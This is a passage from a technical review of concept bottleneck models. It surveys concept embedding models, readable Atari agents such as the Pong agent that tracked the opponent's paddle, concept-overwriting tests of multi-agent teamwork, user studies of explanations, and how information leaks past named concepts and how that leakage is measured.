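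They measured the effect with 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, correcting the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Even with L_int, in 91% of these sequences the error at some point was higher than with no corrections. Also penalizing each correction that increased the error reduced this to 51%, and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Harmful corrections were common but mostly small, and they were more common when the vocabulary omitted more of the relevant information.

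These results all come from classifiers. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their tag-playing policies without L_int, so the failure of corrections on their real robots does not show whether a policy with a side channel could be trained to respond to them.

### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models put the extra information inside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a vector, a list of m numbers, instead of a single number. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the picture, ĉ⁺ for the case that the concept is true and ĉ⁻ for the case that it is false. A small scoring function turns the two vectors into a probability p, and the head receives the mixture

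ĉ = p · ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) · ĉ⁻

If the concept "white wings" has m = 2, ĉ⁺ = (2, 0.5), ĉ⁻ = (−1, 0.3) and p = 0.1, the mixture is (−0.7, 0.32). If a person sees that the wings are white and sets p to 1, the head receives (2, 0.5) instead.

The vectors can make up for missing concepts because they vary with the picture. A bird of another species with white wings might have ĉ⁺ = (2, 1.5), and the head can use the difference in the second number to tell the two species apart. The researchers found that the "white wings" vectors for birds of the same species tended to lie close together.

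During training, the program replaces each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time, which teaches the head to respond to corrections. With the short lists, concept embedding models nearly matched the bottleneck with 20 unnamed units. In the 2022 experiments, correcting concepts improved the accuracy of concept embedding models far more than that of networks with an ordinary side channel of the same size. The concept embedding models also tolerated a few wrong corrections, possibly because even the vector for the wrong value carries useful information about the picture.

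With this design, a concept's value no longer determines what the head receives, so two observations can have the same probability for every concept and still lead to different decisions. Debot and Marra therefore count the vectors as a side channel too. In a policy, entering false values to find where the action changes would be a weaker test, because the result could depend on what else the vectors carry in that frame. The design also assumes yes-or-no concepts, so a quantity such as the ball's height would need a series of statements like "above 100" and "above 120", each with its own two vectors.

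## What do people learn from reading and correcting such a policy?

In 2024, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues read the decisions of a Pong policy with a concept bottleneck and found that its moves hardly depended on the ball. For their paper, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained policies on nine Atari games, inspected them, and corrected several.

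### Objects, relations and a tree

Their agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), use two layers of named features, one for objects and one for relations between them. Each decision has three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, which include type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from these properties, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects along each axis. People write these functions, and training does not change them.
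3. An action selector chooses the move. PPO first trains a small network with two layers of 64 units, and an algorithm called VIPER then fits a decision tree that imitates the network.

For any frame, a person can follow the path through the tree and see which comparisons led to the move. In one frame of Skiing, the tree chose "right" because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

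A person can guide the agent by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions from its lists before training. A shorter list also saves time. On average, guided SCoBots trained for 7.6 hours and unguided ones for 12.5. The other kind of guidance is an extra reward computed from the concepts:

R_extra = Σ α_g · g

Here g is the value of a concept, and α_g is the weight the person gives it. For example, a negative weight on the distance between the paddle and the ball penalises the agent for letting the ball get far from the paddle.

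### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained every agent for 20 million frames and repeated the training with three random seeds. The deep agents in the table are ordinary networks that choose actions directly from pixels.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep agent | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
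| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

The researchers conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents on every game. The guided version is an exception in Boxing, where it scored 28 points lower than the unguided one. In Tennis, the guided SCoBots scored 0 in every run, which may mean they had learned to avoid losing points but not to win any.

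The deep agents were also a weak baseline. On an older version of the same games, the researchers' own deep agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, far above anything in the table. The newer version is harder because it repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. The researchers had also switched off reward clipping, a standard adjustment that limits the size of single rewards during training, so that all agents learned from the same signal. The scores therefore show that a policy restricted to named objects and relations can compete under these conditions, but not that it matches the best a deep agent can do.

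### What the Pong tree showed

The simple Pong policy described earlier compares the ball's height with its own paddle's height. The tree that Delfosse and colleagues extracted from an unguided SCoBot instead compared the opponent's paddle height with its own, and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the game's program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the two heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

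The researchers then tested the agents on a version of Pong that hides the opponent but lets it keep playing. The ball and the agent's own paddle look and move as before, so an agent that follows the ball should still return it. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. Reading the tree had led the researchers to a fault in the deep agents too, whose networks nobody can read in this way.

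An agent might also fail on this version because it has never seen a screen without an opponent. In another version, everything stays visible and the only change is that the opponent stays still after it returns the ball. Agents trained on the ordinary game did worse there too, and a missing opponent can't explain that result.

Before these tests, the deep agents had looked sound. Researchers often inspect such agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that affect the choice of action. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect from a competent player. But the maps do not show whether the agent uses the opponent's paddle to aim its shot or as a substitute for the ball.

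To correct the SCoBots, the researchers removed the opponent from the vocabulary and retrained them. The new agents scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was hidden. They won points with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach, so they did not need to know where the opponent was.

Unlike an intervention, removing a concept changes what the policy can learn and requires new training. Selecting concepts by their action values would probably not have prevented the problem, because in the ordinary game the opponent's height distinguishes almost the same states as the ball's height. The correction therefore depended on someone knowing that a good player should follow the ball.

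### Corrections that needed new rewards

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots stayed there and punched. The SCoBots' concepts were adequate, but the game rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. The reward is the number of pixels the agent moves left on even-numbered floors or right on odd-numbered ones, plus a fifth of the number it moves up. For example, an agent on an even-numbered floor that moves four pixels left and five pixels up receives 4 + 1 = 5. With this reward, the guided SCoBots completed the level in every evaluation.

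Skiing is difficult for a different reason: the agent receives a large reward for the pairs of flags it skied between, but only at the end of the run, so it has trouble learning which of its many earlier moves earned that reward. Until then, it receives only a time penalty of between 3 and 7 points at every step. The deep agents and the unguided SCoBots had identical scores, with the same spread between runs, and both did worse than random play.

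The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. When they also rewarded speed, the agent skied down the slope and scored −6,530. They describe this as reaching human scores, but it is 83 on a scale where random play is 0 and the human score is 100.

They also rewarded agents for staying level with the ball in Pong, where an untrained agent rarely wins a point. A winning shot usually has to come off the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle, and a random agent needed about 2,230 steps to score a point. The extra reward reduced this to about 820 steps. Agents trained with it did not depend on the opponent's position either, so there was more than one way to remove the shortcut.

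Named positions make such rewards easy to write, but the bottleneck may have contributed little to the results in Kangaroo and Skiing. Anyone watching the screen can see that the kangaroo never climbs, without reading a tree. The extra rewards also contain a lot of advice about how to play, and the deep agents did not receive them. Training a deep agent with the same rewards, computed from the game's memory, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the rewards alone. The Pong case is stronger evidence that reading a policy is useful, because an agent that follows the opponent's paddle looks the same on screen as one that follows the ball.

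### What a network can rebuild unseen

Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents without the relations, leaving only object properties such as positions. This reduced the decision trees' scores in six of the nine games, but noticeably reduced the neural action selectors' scores only in Seaquest.

A tree that uses one concept per question must be given such relations as separate concepts, but a network can compute them internally. A network may therefore still be able to use information that a person tried to remove by deleting a concept. If the researchers had deleted only the distance between the two paddles in Pong, a neural action selector could have recomputed it from their positions, and the concept layer would not have shown this. Deleting the opponent as an object also removes its position.

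The researchers avoided the hardest part of the problem, finding the objects, by using an extractor that read them from the game's memory with almost perfect accuracy. To imitate a realistic extractor, they made it miss 5% of objects and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels. SCoBots with neural action selectors learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But the simulated errors did not depend on what was on the screen, and a real extractor may repeatedly fail on the same object. Lists of objects also omit some information the agent needs, such as the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

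### Learning the objects from pixels

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the game's memory with an object extractor that learns from pictures. The extractor is a variational autoencoder that describes each object by a position and an appearance, and stores the background separately. This built-in structure partly replaces the labels used elsewhere. Two extra penalties use the motion between frames to improve the positions and keep an object's code similar from one frame to the next. A clustering program then sorts the objects into types, and a tracking program follows them across frames so the agent can calculate speeds.

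To build the action selector, the researchers trained a network with PPO and converted it into if-then rules that decide by majority vote. The table shows average scores over five games for networks with two layers. The highest possible score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing. For the short vocabulary column, the researchers deleted concepts before training.

| Source of objects | Action selector | Pong, short vocabulary | Pong, full vocabulary | Boxing, full vocabulary |
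|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Network | 19.0 | 17.4 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 4.8 | 91.2 |
| Pixels | Network | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Pixels | Rules | 14.4 | −7.6 | 51.8 |

A deep agent that played from the images scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. Learning the objects from pixels therefore lowered the score only a little in Pong. In Boxing, it lowered the score by 28 points with a network and 39 with rules, because the extractor was not accurate enough and its errors carried over into later steps. In Skiing, the extractor identified only about four in five objects correctly and mistook many trees for the skier, which Grandien and colleagues expect would confuse a policy. They did not train one, because the game's delayed reward makes it too hard to learn without additional techniques.

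In the two Pong columns, the network using objects from pixels scored 16.8 with either vocabulary. Converting it into rules lowered the score by 2.4 points with the short vocabulary and by 24.4 with the full one. Deleting concepts did not change the network's score here, but it made the network's behaviour much easier to express as rules. The effect is not general, since in Boxing the best set of rules for objects from pixels used the full vocabulary.

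The rules are also hard to read. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there are many of them, that their conditions are long, and that rules recommending different actions can apply to the same frame. To learn why the agent moved up, a person would have to find every rule that applied and count their votes. A fault like the one in Pong would therefore be hardest to find in the version closest to realistic conditions.

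### Readable policies on easier games

A policy may still have other shortcuts after one is removed. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on altered Atari games without training them further. Most of the altered games were easier than the originals. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and the coconuts they throw are gone.

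Across about 30 altered versions of 17 games, every type of agent did worse than in the originals. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, at 20%. Their decision trees lost less than 30% in nine of 15 selected games, each with one alteration. Colour changes hardly affected agents that work from lists of objects, but most gameplay changes caused large losses.

About 130 people also played these 15 games. Each person learned one original game and then tried its altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The alterations therefore made most of the games easier for people, so greater difficulty can't easily explain the agents' losses.

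Named objects seem to protect a policy from some shortcuts, such as relying on a particular colour, but not from others. Other features of an agent can also offer some protection. IMPALA, a deep agent with a larger network than the other deep agents, still scored above human level on average in the altered games, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Blüml and colleagues tested how finished policies behave, but did not ask anyone to read the trees and predict which alterations would cause trouble. Such a test would show whether reading can find these faults before a policy fails.

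### Overwriting concepts to study teamwork

Hiding the opponent in Pong required modifying the game, but with a concept bottleneck, a researcher can run a similar test by overwriting the opponent's position inside the policy. Grupen used this approach to find out whether agents that share a task are working together, which a high score alone does not show.

Grupen replaces a concept's predicted value with a fixed one, such as zero, throughout a game and measures the effect on the reward:

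effect = average return with predicted values − average return with the overwritten value

An agent that coordinates with its teammate must use information about the teammate, so overwriting that information should lower the return. An experiment tested this with ten policies trained using the joint loss with λ = 0.1 on a cooking game in which two agents bring tomatoes to a pot and deliver soup. Each policy played 100 test games with each of five random seeds.

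One kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so the agents could share the work or cook separately. In one policy, one agent carried tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Overwriting all of the agents' information about each other made the return collapse. In another policy, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same change made no difference. Recordings of the games are consistent with both results.

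Grupen then overwrote the concepts about the teammate one at a time, and only the teammate's orientation mattered. He repeated the test with fixed orientations that occur in normal play and with ones that do not, to check whether unusual values had confused the policy, and the result held for both. When he trained new policies without the orientation concept, they came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup. He takes this as a sign that such teams rely on narrow conventions, which may be one reason they often cooperate badly with unfamiliar partners.

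The same method can identify an agent that contributes nothing. Grupen overwrote what each agent knew about itself, including its position and orientation. The return fell sharply when both agents were productive, and slightly when only one was productive but the two shared a workspace. It did not change when the agent whose information was overwritten stood still for the whole game.

In a game of capture the flag, he applied the test during training, just after the red team had found a winning strategy. One red player did worse only when he overwrote concepts about itself, its own flag or the opposing attacker, which suggests that it was defending. The other depended on concepts about both flags and all the other players, as an attacker would. Recordings again confirmed the roles.

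Larger groups are harder to analyse, because one agent's mistake can affect everyone. Grupen therefore compares the effects of different overwrites. For each overwrite, a regression predicts its outcome from the outcomes of all the others, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights mark pairs of overwrites with similar effects.

His own example is a two-room game for two agents. In the first room, each agent earns 1 for pulling the correct one of two levers. If both succeed, agent 1 enters the second room and earns another 1 for choosing the correct one of two doors. Agent 1 normally earns 2, but it earns 1.5 on average if an overwrite randomizes its choice of door. It also earns 1.5 on average if an overwrite randomizes agent 2's choice of lever, because agent 1 then reaches the second room only half the time. The regression links the two overwrites, and the link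 reflects agent 1's real dependence on agent 2.

In a game where agents harvest fruit and must clean a river for the fruit to grow, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 changed together under the overwrites and the two agents moved closer together, so they seemed to be coordinating. The regression found no link between the two agents' concepts about each other, but it found a strong link between two of agent 1's concepts, the position of the nearest pollution and the orientation of agent 4. A recording showed that agents 1 and 2 had collided.

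A link of this kind means only that two changes had similar consequences, which can happen by coincidence. If a policy can get the same information from either of two concepts, overwriting one at a time may change nothing, even though the policy needs one of them. A large effect shows that the policy uses a unit, but the unit may also carry information that its name doesn't describe.

### Do users understand the policy better?

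In all these studies, researchers read or tested policies that they or their colleagues had built. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested explanations on people recruited online, although its agents had no concept bottleneck. A separate model matches each move with a written explanation built from concepts. In Connect 4, where players drop discs into a grid to get four in a row, the reasons given for choosing a column might be that it controls the centre and makes three in a row.

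The participants played two practice games and three scored games. They then interacted with an expert agent while receiving one type of explanation, or none, and finally played three more scored games. The researchers compared how much the scores improved.

A Connect 4 study divided 75 people among five conditions. Those who received concept-based explanations improved significantly more than those who received no information, only the agent's next move, or a numerical comparison of the possible moves. They improved about as much as a group whose explanations came from expert-written rules, although the model chose the wrong explanation about 14% of the time.

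In the second game, Lunar Lander, the player lands a spacecraft by firing its engines, which requires a new decision every fraction of a second. The researchers divided 105 people among seven conditions. Explaining each action by listing every relevant concept did not help significantly. People improved only when the researchers both removed the less urgent concepts and combined repeated actions, such as a series of engine firings that reduce the tilt, into one statement. The bottleneck in a policy like the one for Pong also produces a new list of values for every decision, so the complete list may be accurate but too much to follow while the game is running.

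Better play is an indirect measure of understanding. The scores came from the agents' reward functions, which reward much of what the explanations mention, such as making three in a row. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people doing what they had read was good.

The explanations also describe what a move achieves, which may not be why the agent chose it. For the faulty Pong agent, such a model could generate the true statement that the paddle moved up towards the ball. The user would learn something useful about Pong but get the same false impression of the agent as from the importance maps. An explanation that follows the path through the SCoBot tree would have included the opponent's paddle.

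Das and colleagues also use a stricter definition of a concept, which requires it to relate a move to the goal of the game. In chess, "king safety" qualifies, but the square on which a knight stands does not. The ball's height in Pong would not qualify either, so their results give little evidence on whether people without training can use the raw values in a bottleneck.

Balloch noted in 2025, in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, that tests with users are rare in this area. Bogani and colleagues ran experiments in which people corrected a classifier's concepts, but these used emails and still photographs. A direct test for policies would give people an agent with a known fault, such as the Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle, and compare how many find the fault using the tree, an importance map, or only a recording of the game.

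## Do the units carry only what their names say?

Reading a policy and correcting it both assume that each unit holds its concept and nothing else, and training does not guarantee this. Take a Pong policy with a single concept, "ball above paddle". The concept is true in two situations that need different actions:

- The ball is above the paddle and rising, so the paddle should move up.
- The ball is above the paddle but falling steeply and will arrive below it, so the paddle should move down.

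If the head receives only "true" for "the ball is above the paddle", it has to treat a rising ball and a falling ball alike. But suppose the concept predictor outputs 0.90 when the ball is rising and 0.99 when it is falling. A person reading the bottleneck would take either number to mean that the ball is above the paddle, and both count as correct in concept accuracy. The head can still learn to move the paddle up for values below 0.95 and down for values above it.

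This code adds little to the log loss, which is 0.105 for an output of 0.90 and 0.010 for 0.99. If the two situations are equally common, the loss averages 0.058, compared with 0.010 if the predictor output 0.99 both times. The difference is 0.048, so in joint training the code lowers the total loss whenever it reduces L_RL by more than 0.048λ. With outputs of 0.98 and 0.99, that threshold would be only 0.005λ. Cunningham's autoencoders carried hidden extra bits in much the same way.

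The code also makes a correct intervention harmful. When the ball is rising, the unit outputs 0.90 and the paddle rightly moves up. A person who is certain that the ball is above the paddle might replace 0.90 with 1. The head then responds as it would to a falling ball and moves the paddle down.

### Leakage without joint training

If the reward produces the code, training the concept predictor without the reward should prevent it. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested this in 2021, after finding that jointly trained units encode more than their concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers left every 4 and 5 out of the data, so both concepts were false for every picture,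 and a network given the true concept values could do no better than chance.

They trained the concept predictor on these labels alone, froze it, and trained a second network on its outputs. The second network was right 69% of the time. The predictor had little to learn except to output low probabilities, but these still varied, roughly following the main direction in which the pictures differ. That direction alone is enough to correctly classify 86% of the digits as odd or even.

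Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a predicted probability depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also reflects other properties of the picture. In a smaller experiment with two input features and three concepts, a network reached 74.5% accuracy with the true concept values, 95.9% with predicted values, and 89.5% with predictions squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The amount of leakage can therefore depend on details such as the output function, even when the data and concepts stay the same.

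A policy trained sequentially has the same weakness. The reward cannot change the concept units, but the head can learn to use any information they already contain.

### Whether hard concepts leak

Rounding 0.90 and 0.99 to 1 removes any information encoded in the difference between them. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat networks with hard concepts and separately trained parts as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, based on an experiment with meaningless concepts. They used pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and each concept was true for pictures on one side of a random plane through the space of pixel values and false for the rest. As they added concepts, a network that received only the hard values became better at telling odd digits from even ones. A network that received soft values was more accurate still, and approached the 99% that a network reached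 directly from the pixels.

The disagreement is about definitions. The hard values in this experiment were the true ones, so no unit held information beyond its own concept. True answers to many arbitrary questions can still, together, narrow down which digit a picture shows. The experiment is a good reason not to treat high task accuracy as a sign that the concepts are relevant, but it does not show that any unit carries hidden information.

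Errors in hard values can carry information that the concept names don't convey. Suppose a predictor wrongly outputs "false" for "ball above paddle" whenever the ball is above the paddle and falling. A head trained on these outputs would learn to move down when it receives "false", which is the right move for the falling ball even though the stated reason is wrong. A head trained on true concept values could not learn to use the predictor's mistakes, so rounding gives full protection only when the predictor and head are trained separately.

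### Why a label does not confine a unit

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective has a gap. It requires that people can recover the concept from the unit, but it doesn't require the unit to discard everything else. In terms of mutual information, training raises I(z_j; c_j), where z_j is the unit and c_j its concept. A unit that stored the whole picture would meet this requirement. To confine the unit, training would also have to reduce

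I(z_j; x | c_j)

which is the information that the unit holds about the input x once the concept is known.

The gap in the Pong example is visible in the logits, where a probability of 0.90 corresponds to 2.2 and 0.99 to 4.6. The log loss is low for any large positive logit, so a wide range of values remains available to carry other information. Almudévar and colleagues narrow this range by giving each yes-or-no unit a fixed target, 3 for "true" and −3 for "false", and penalising the squared distance from it. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty pulls both 2.2 and 4.6 towards 3, and the noise obscures the remaining difference.

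One test of the method used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The task was to distinguish animals from vehicles, and the concepts were the eight classes other than "airplane" and "bird". A network that used only these concepts should have low confidence on a photograph of an airplane, because none of the eight applies. The standard bottleneck classified airplanes and birds with confidence. The network with the new penalty was much less confident on those two classes but remained confident on the other eight.

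The researchers then measured how much the units reveal about features that matter for the task but are missing from the vocabulary. The table shows what percentage of the uncertainty about such a feature the units remove, beyond what the true concept values already remove. Lower values mean less leakage.

| Images | Network without concepts | Concept bottleneck | Concept embedding model | Bottleneck with strongest penalty |
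|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.5 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 11.0 |
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3d | 45.5 | 8.1 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| CelebA | 10.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 8.0 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

MPI3D and Shapes3d were the only datasets on which the standard bottleneck held clearly less of this information than a network trained without concepts. Units also kept information about features that had no bearing on the answer. In Shapes3d, where the task was to name an object's shape, knowing the units' values removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the object's orientation. Unlike a code learned to pass extra information, this leftover information can remain even when training doesn't reward it. The penalty eliminated it even at the lowest setting.

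### Two ways to measure leakage

Parisini and colleagues score leakage one unit at a time. Their concepts-task leakage score compares how much the predicted value ĉ_i and the true value c_i reveal about the correct answer y:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain it is before we know the concepts. Suppose that the ball is above the paddle in half of all frames and rising in half of those, and that the paddle should always move down when the ball is below it. "Up" is then right in a quarter of frames, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. The true concept, whether the ball is above the paddle, removes 0.31 bits of this, or 38%. A unit that outputs 0.90 when a ball above the paddle is rising and 0.99 when it is falling removes all of it. The score is therefore 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, and rounding the unit's output to 0 or 1 would bring the score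 to 0.

Their interconcept leakage score makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts. They give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread). The two are correlated, but doctors define and assess them separately. If the unit for grade also encodes the stage, a doctor who corrects the grade unintentionally changes the stage information too.

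Accuracy scores can miss even severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on Shapes3d, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with true values, the first network still got every answer right, but the second's accuracy fell to about 33%. The leakage scores distinguished the two networks without any interventions.

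Across six artificial data sets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the accuracy lost through such replacements ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. In every data set, it was higher than the correlation for the oracle impurity score, an older measure based on how well small networks can predict one concept from another's unit. The interconcept score had a higher correlation than the older measure in only three of the six. A more basic flaw of the older measure is that it gives substantial scores even to hard networks that have no leakage by construction.

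Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, look at all the units together. They ask how much the predicted concepts reveal about the answer once all the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the Pong example, knowing the true concept leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits, and the predicted value removes it, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. The researchers estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together.

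The two approaches can disagree. If the unit for grade also encodes the stage, and the stage helps predict the answer, the concepts-task score for grade rises. Makonnen and colleagues' measure stays at zero because the true list already includes the stage. Their measure therefore detects only information from outside the vocabulary, while Parisini and colleagues' scores also detect named information stored in the wrong unit.

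Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with 30 controlled levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as leakage did, most reliably when the classifiers were built from many small decision trees. They fluctuated when there were many concepts and a lot of noise. Some were negative, although the true value can't be, so a small estimate is weak evidence for or against leakage.

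### Four causes

With their scores, Parisini and colleagues identified four conditions that increase leakage:

- **Weak supervision.** Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. With λ above about 10, the networks sometimes learned the task poorly.
- **Units with too much room.** For yes-or-no concepts, logits leaked more than probabilities, and raising λ reduced the leakage less.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.
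- **A head that is too simple.** When the answer was a nonlinear function of the concepts, a weighted sum led to more leakage in seven of nine comparisons. The units had to hold the combinations that the head could not compute, so a head that is easier to read can make the concepts themselves less reliable.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed the effect of a missing concept in a simple case. Three independent numbers are each positive or negative, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. Someone who knows the signs of only two numbers can be right at most 75% of the time, because the answer depends on the third number whenever the two signs differ. A jointly trained bottleneck with units for only two of the signs was right more than 90% of the time, and both units also held information about the third sign. The researchers then added a third, unnamed unit, hoping it would encode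 the missing sign. It did not do so consistently, and in some runs it also encoded the named concepts.

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector, which gives the network far more room for information than a single value does. If a vector held only its yes-or-no concept, the vectors for different pictures would form two groups. Parisini and colleagues found further groups that corresponded to the correct answer and to other concepts, at every setting they tried. Stronger supervision cleaned up the probabilities that a person sees but increased the information about other concepts in the vectors that the head uses. The researchers chose data in which the concepts were nearly independent, so relationships between the true concepts did not explain this overlap. They could not subtract a baseline as they did for single values, because estimates for quantities of different length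 are not comparable, so the result shows a trend and not an exact amount of leakage.

### What hard concepts and separate training cost

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez compared the training methods on two tasks whose concepts contain all the information needed. One task uses hospital records to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, with 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The other is the bird task with 112 concepts. Each cell gives the percentage of cases in which the network predicted every concept correctly, followed by the percentage in which it gave the right answer.

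| Network | Hospital records | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7; 45.9 | 48.1; 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7; 47.6 | 46.1; 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7; 48.0 | 47.7; 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6; 48.0 | 47.9; 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1; 47.9 | 0.1; 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7; 46.6 | 68.0; 79.5 |
| Hard, linked concepts | 41.0; 48.5 | 81.4; 81.7 |

The clearest sign of leakage is that the joint bird network with λ = 0.01 identified 82% of the species correctly but almost never predicted every concept correctly. Soft networks trained independently scored about 2 percentage points lower than the best joint network on the hospital records and 10 points lower on the birds. Networks with hard concepts scored 1.4 and 3.2 points lower.

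Leakage explains only part of the table. The task cannot influence the concepts of an independently trained network, yet the soft network trained this way got every bird concept right 48% of the time, compared with 68% for the hard network. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard network on the birds for 150 passes through the data and the soft networks for 60. They also gave the hard network a two-layer head and the soft networks a weighted sum.

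They attribute some of the accuracy lost with hard concepts to a fixable flaw in the concept predictor. A standard predictor estimates each concept separately, so it can output "fur" and "scales" for the same animal. A head that receives probabilities can learn from them that the two exclude each other, but a head that receives hard values cannot. The network with linked concepts predicts them one at a time, taking into account those it has already predicted. This removed most of the remaining gap in task accuracy, although each pass through the hospital data took more than six times as long.

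The results of Parisini and colleagues suggest when hard concepts substantially reduce task accuracy. Each cell in this table gives the task accuracy of a soft network trained with a high λ, then that of a hard network. TabularToy has seven numbers per example, and dSprites has pictures of simple flat shapes.

| Setting | TabularToy | dSprites | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts, suitable head | 98.8%; 99.0% | 93.5%; 94.4% | 100%; 100% |
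| Some concepts missing | 79.9%; 78.7% | 68.2%; 70.1% | 67.5%; 65.3% |
| Head too simple | 77.6%; 71.3% | 98.3%; 92.8% | 99.8%; 85.4% |

Networks with hard concepts are almost as accurate as those with soft ones when the vocabulary is complete and the head is suitable. The difference is also small when concepts are missing, because strong supervision already stops the soft network from making up for most of the loss. It is large when the head is too simple, but a more flexible head would probably help more than soft values. These results come from small artificial tasks. On the bird data, the gap between hard networks and more permissive ones becomes very large when most of the concepts are missing.

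### What an information penalty costs

The penalty of Galliamov and colleagues allows graded values but limits the information they can carry. It raised the accuracy of a soft joint network from 70.8% to 72.7% on the birds, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, a collection of everyday photographs. Results were mixed on animal photographs, where one version of the penalty lowered the accuracy of an independently trained hard network from 83.6% to 82.3%. On average, the penalty improves accuracy, which is surprising because it is meant to remove information that networks use to improve their accuracy.

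The objective may explain this. It rewards information about the answer, I(C; Y), and penalises information about the input, I(X; C), with a weight β that the researchers set to 0.5. In the Pong example, the code that separates rising from falling balls adds 0.5 bits to both quantities. This raises the reward by 0.5 and the penalty by only 0.25, so the two terms together favour the code. The concept labels still oppose it, as they did before. The penalty should remove information irrelevant to the answer, such as the orientation of an object in Shapes3d, but the two terms together do not push the network to drop extra information that helps with the task. The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues targets both kinds of extra information, and they accept that it must lower task accuracy when the vocabulary is incomplete.

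Galliamov and colleagues report less leakage with the penalty, but they measured it with the oracle impurity score and a related score that Parisini and colleagues found even less reliable. The soft joint network's impurity score on the birds fell from 4.7 to 2.0 with the penalty. An independently trained hard network without the penalty scored 3.8, although it should have had no leakage. Their intervention tests are better evidence. As they corrected progressively more groups of bird concepts, the soft joint network's accuracy averaged 54% without the penalty and about 65% with it. They also found that the penalised bottlenecks sometimes held more information about the input than ordinary ones, so the benefit may come partly from more informative units and not only from purer ones.

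### The case for leakage

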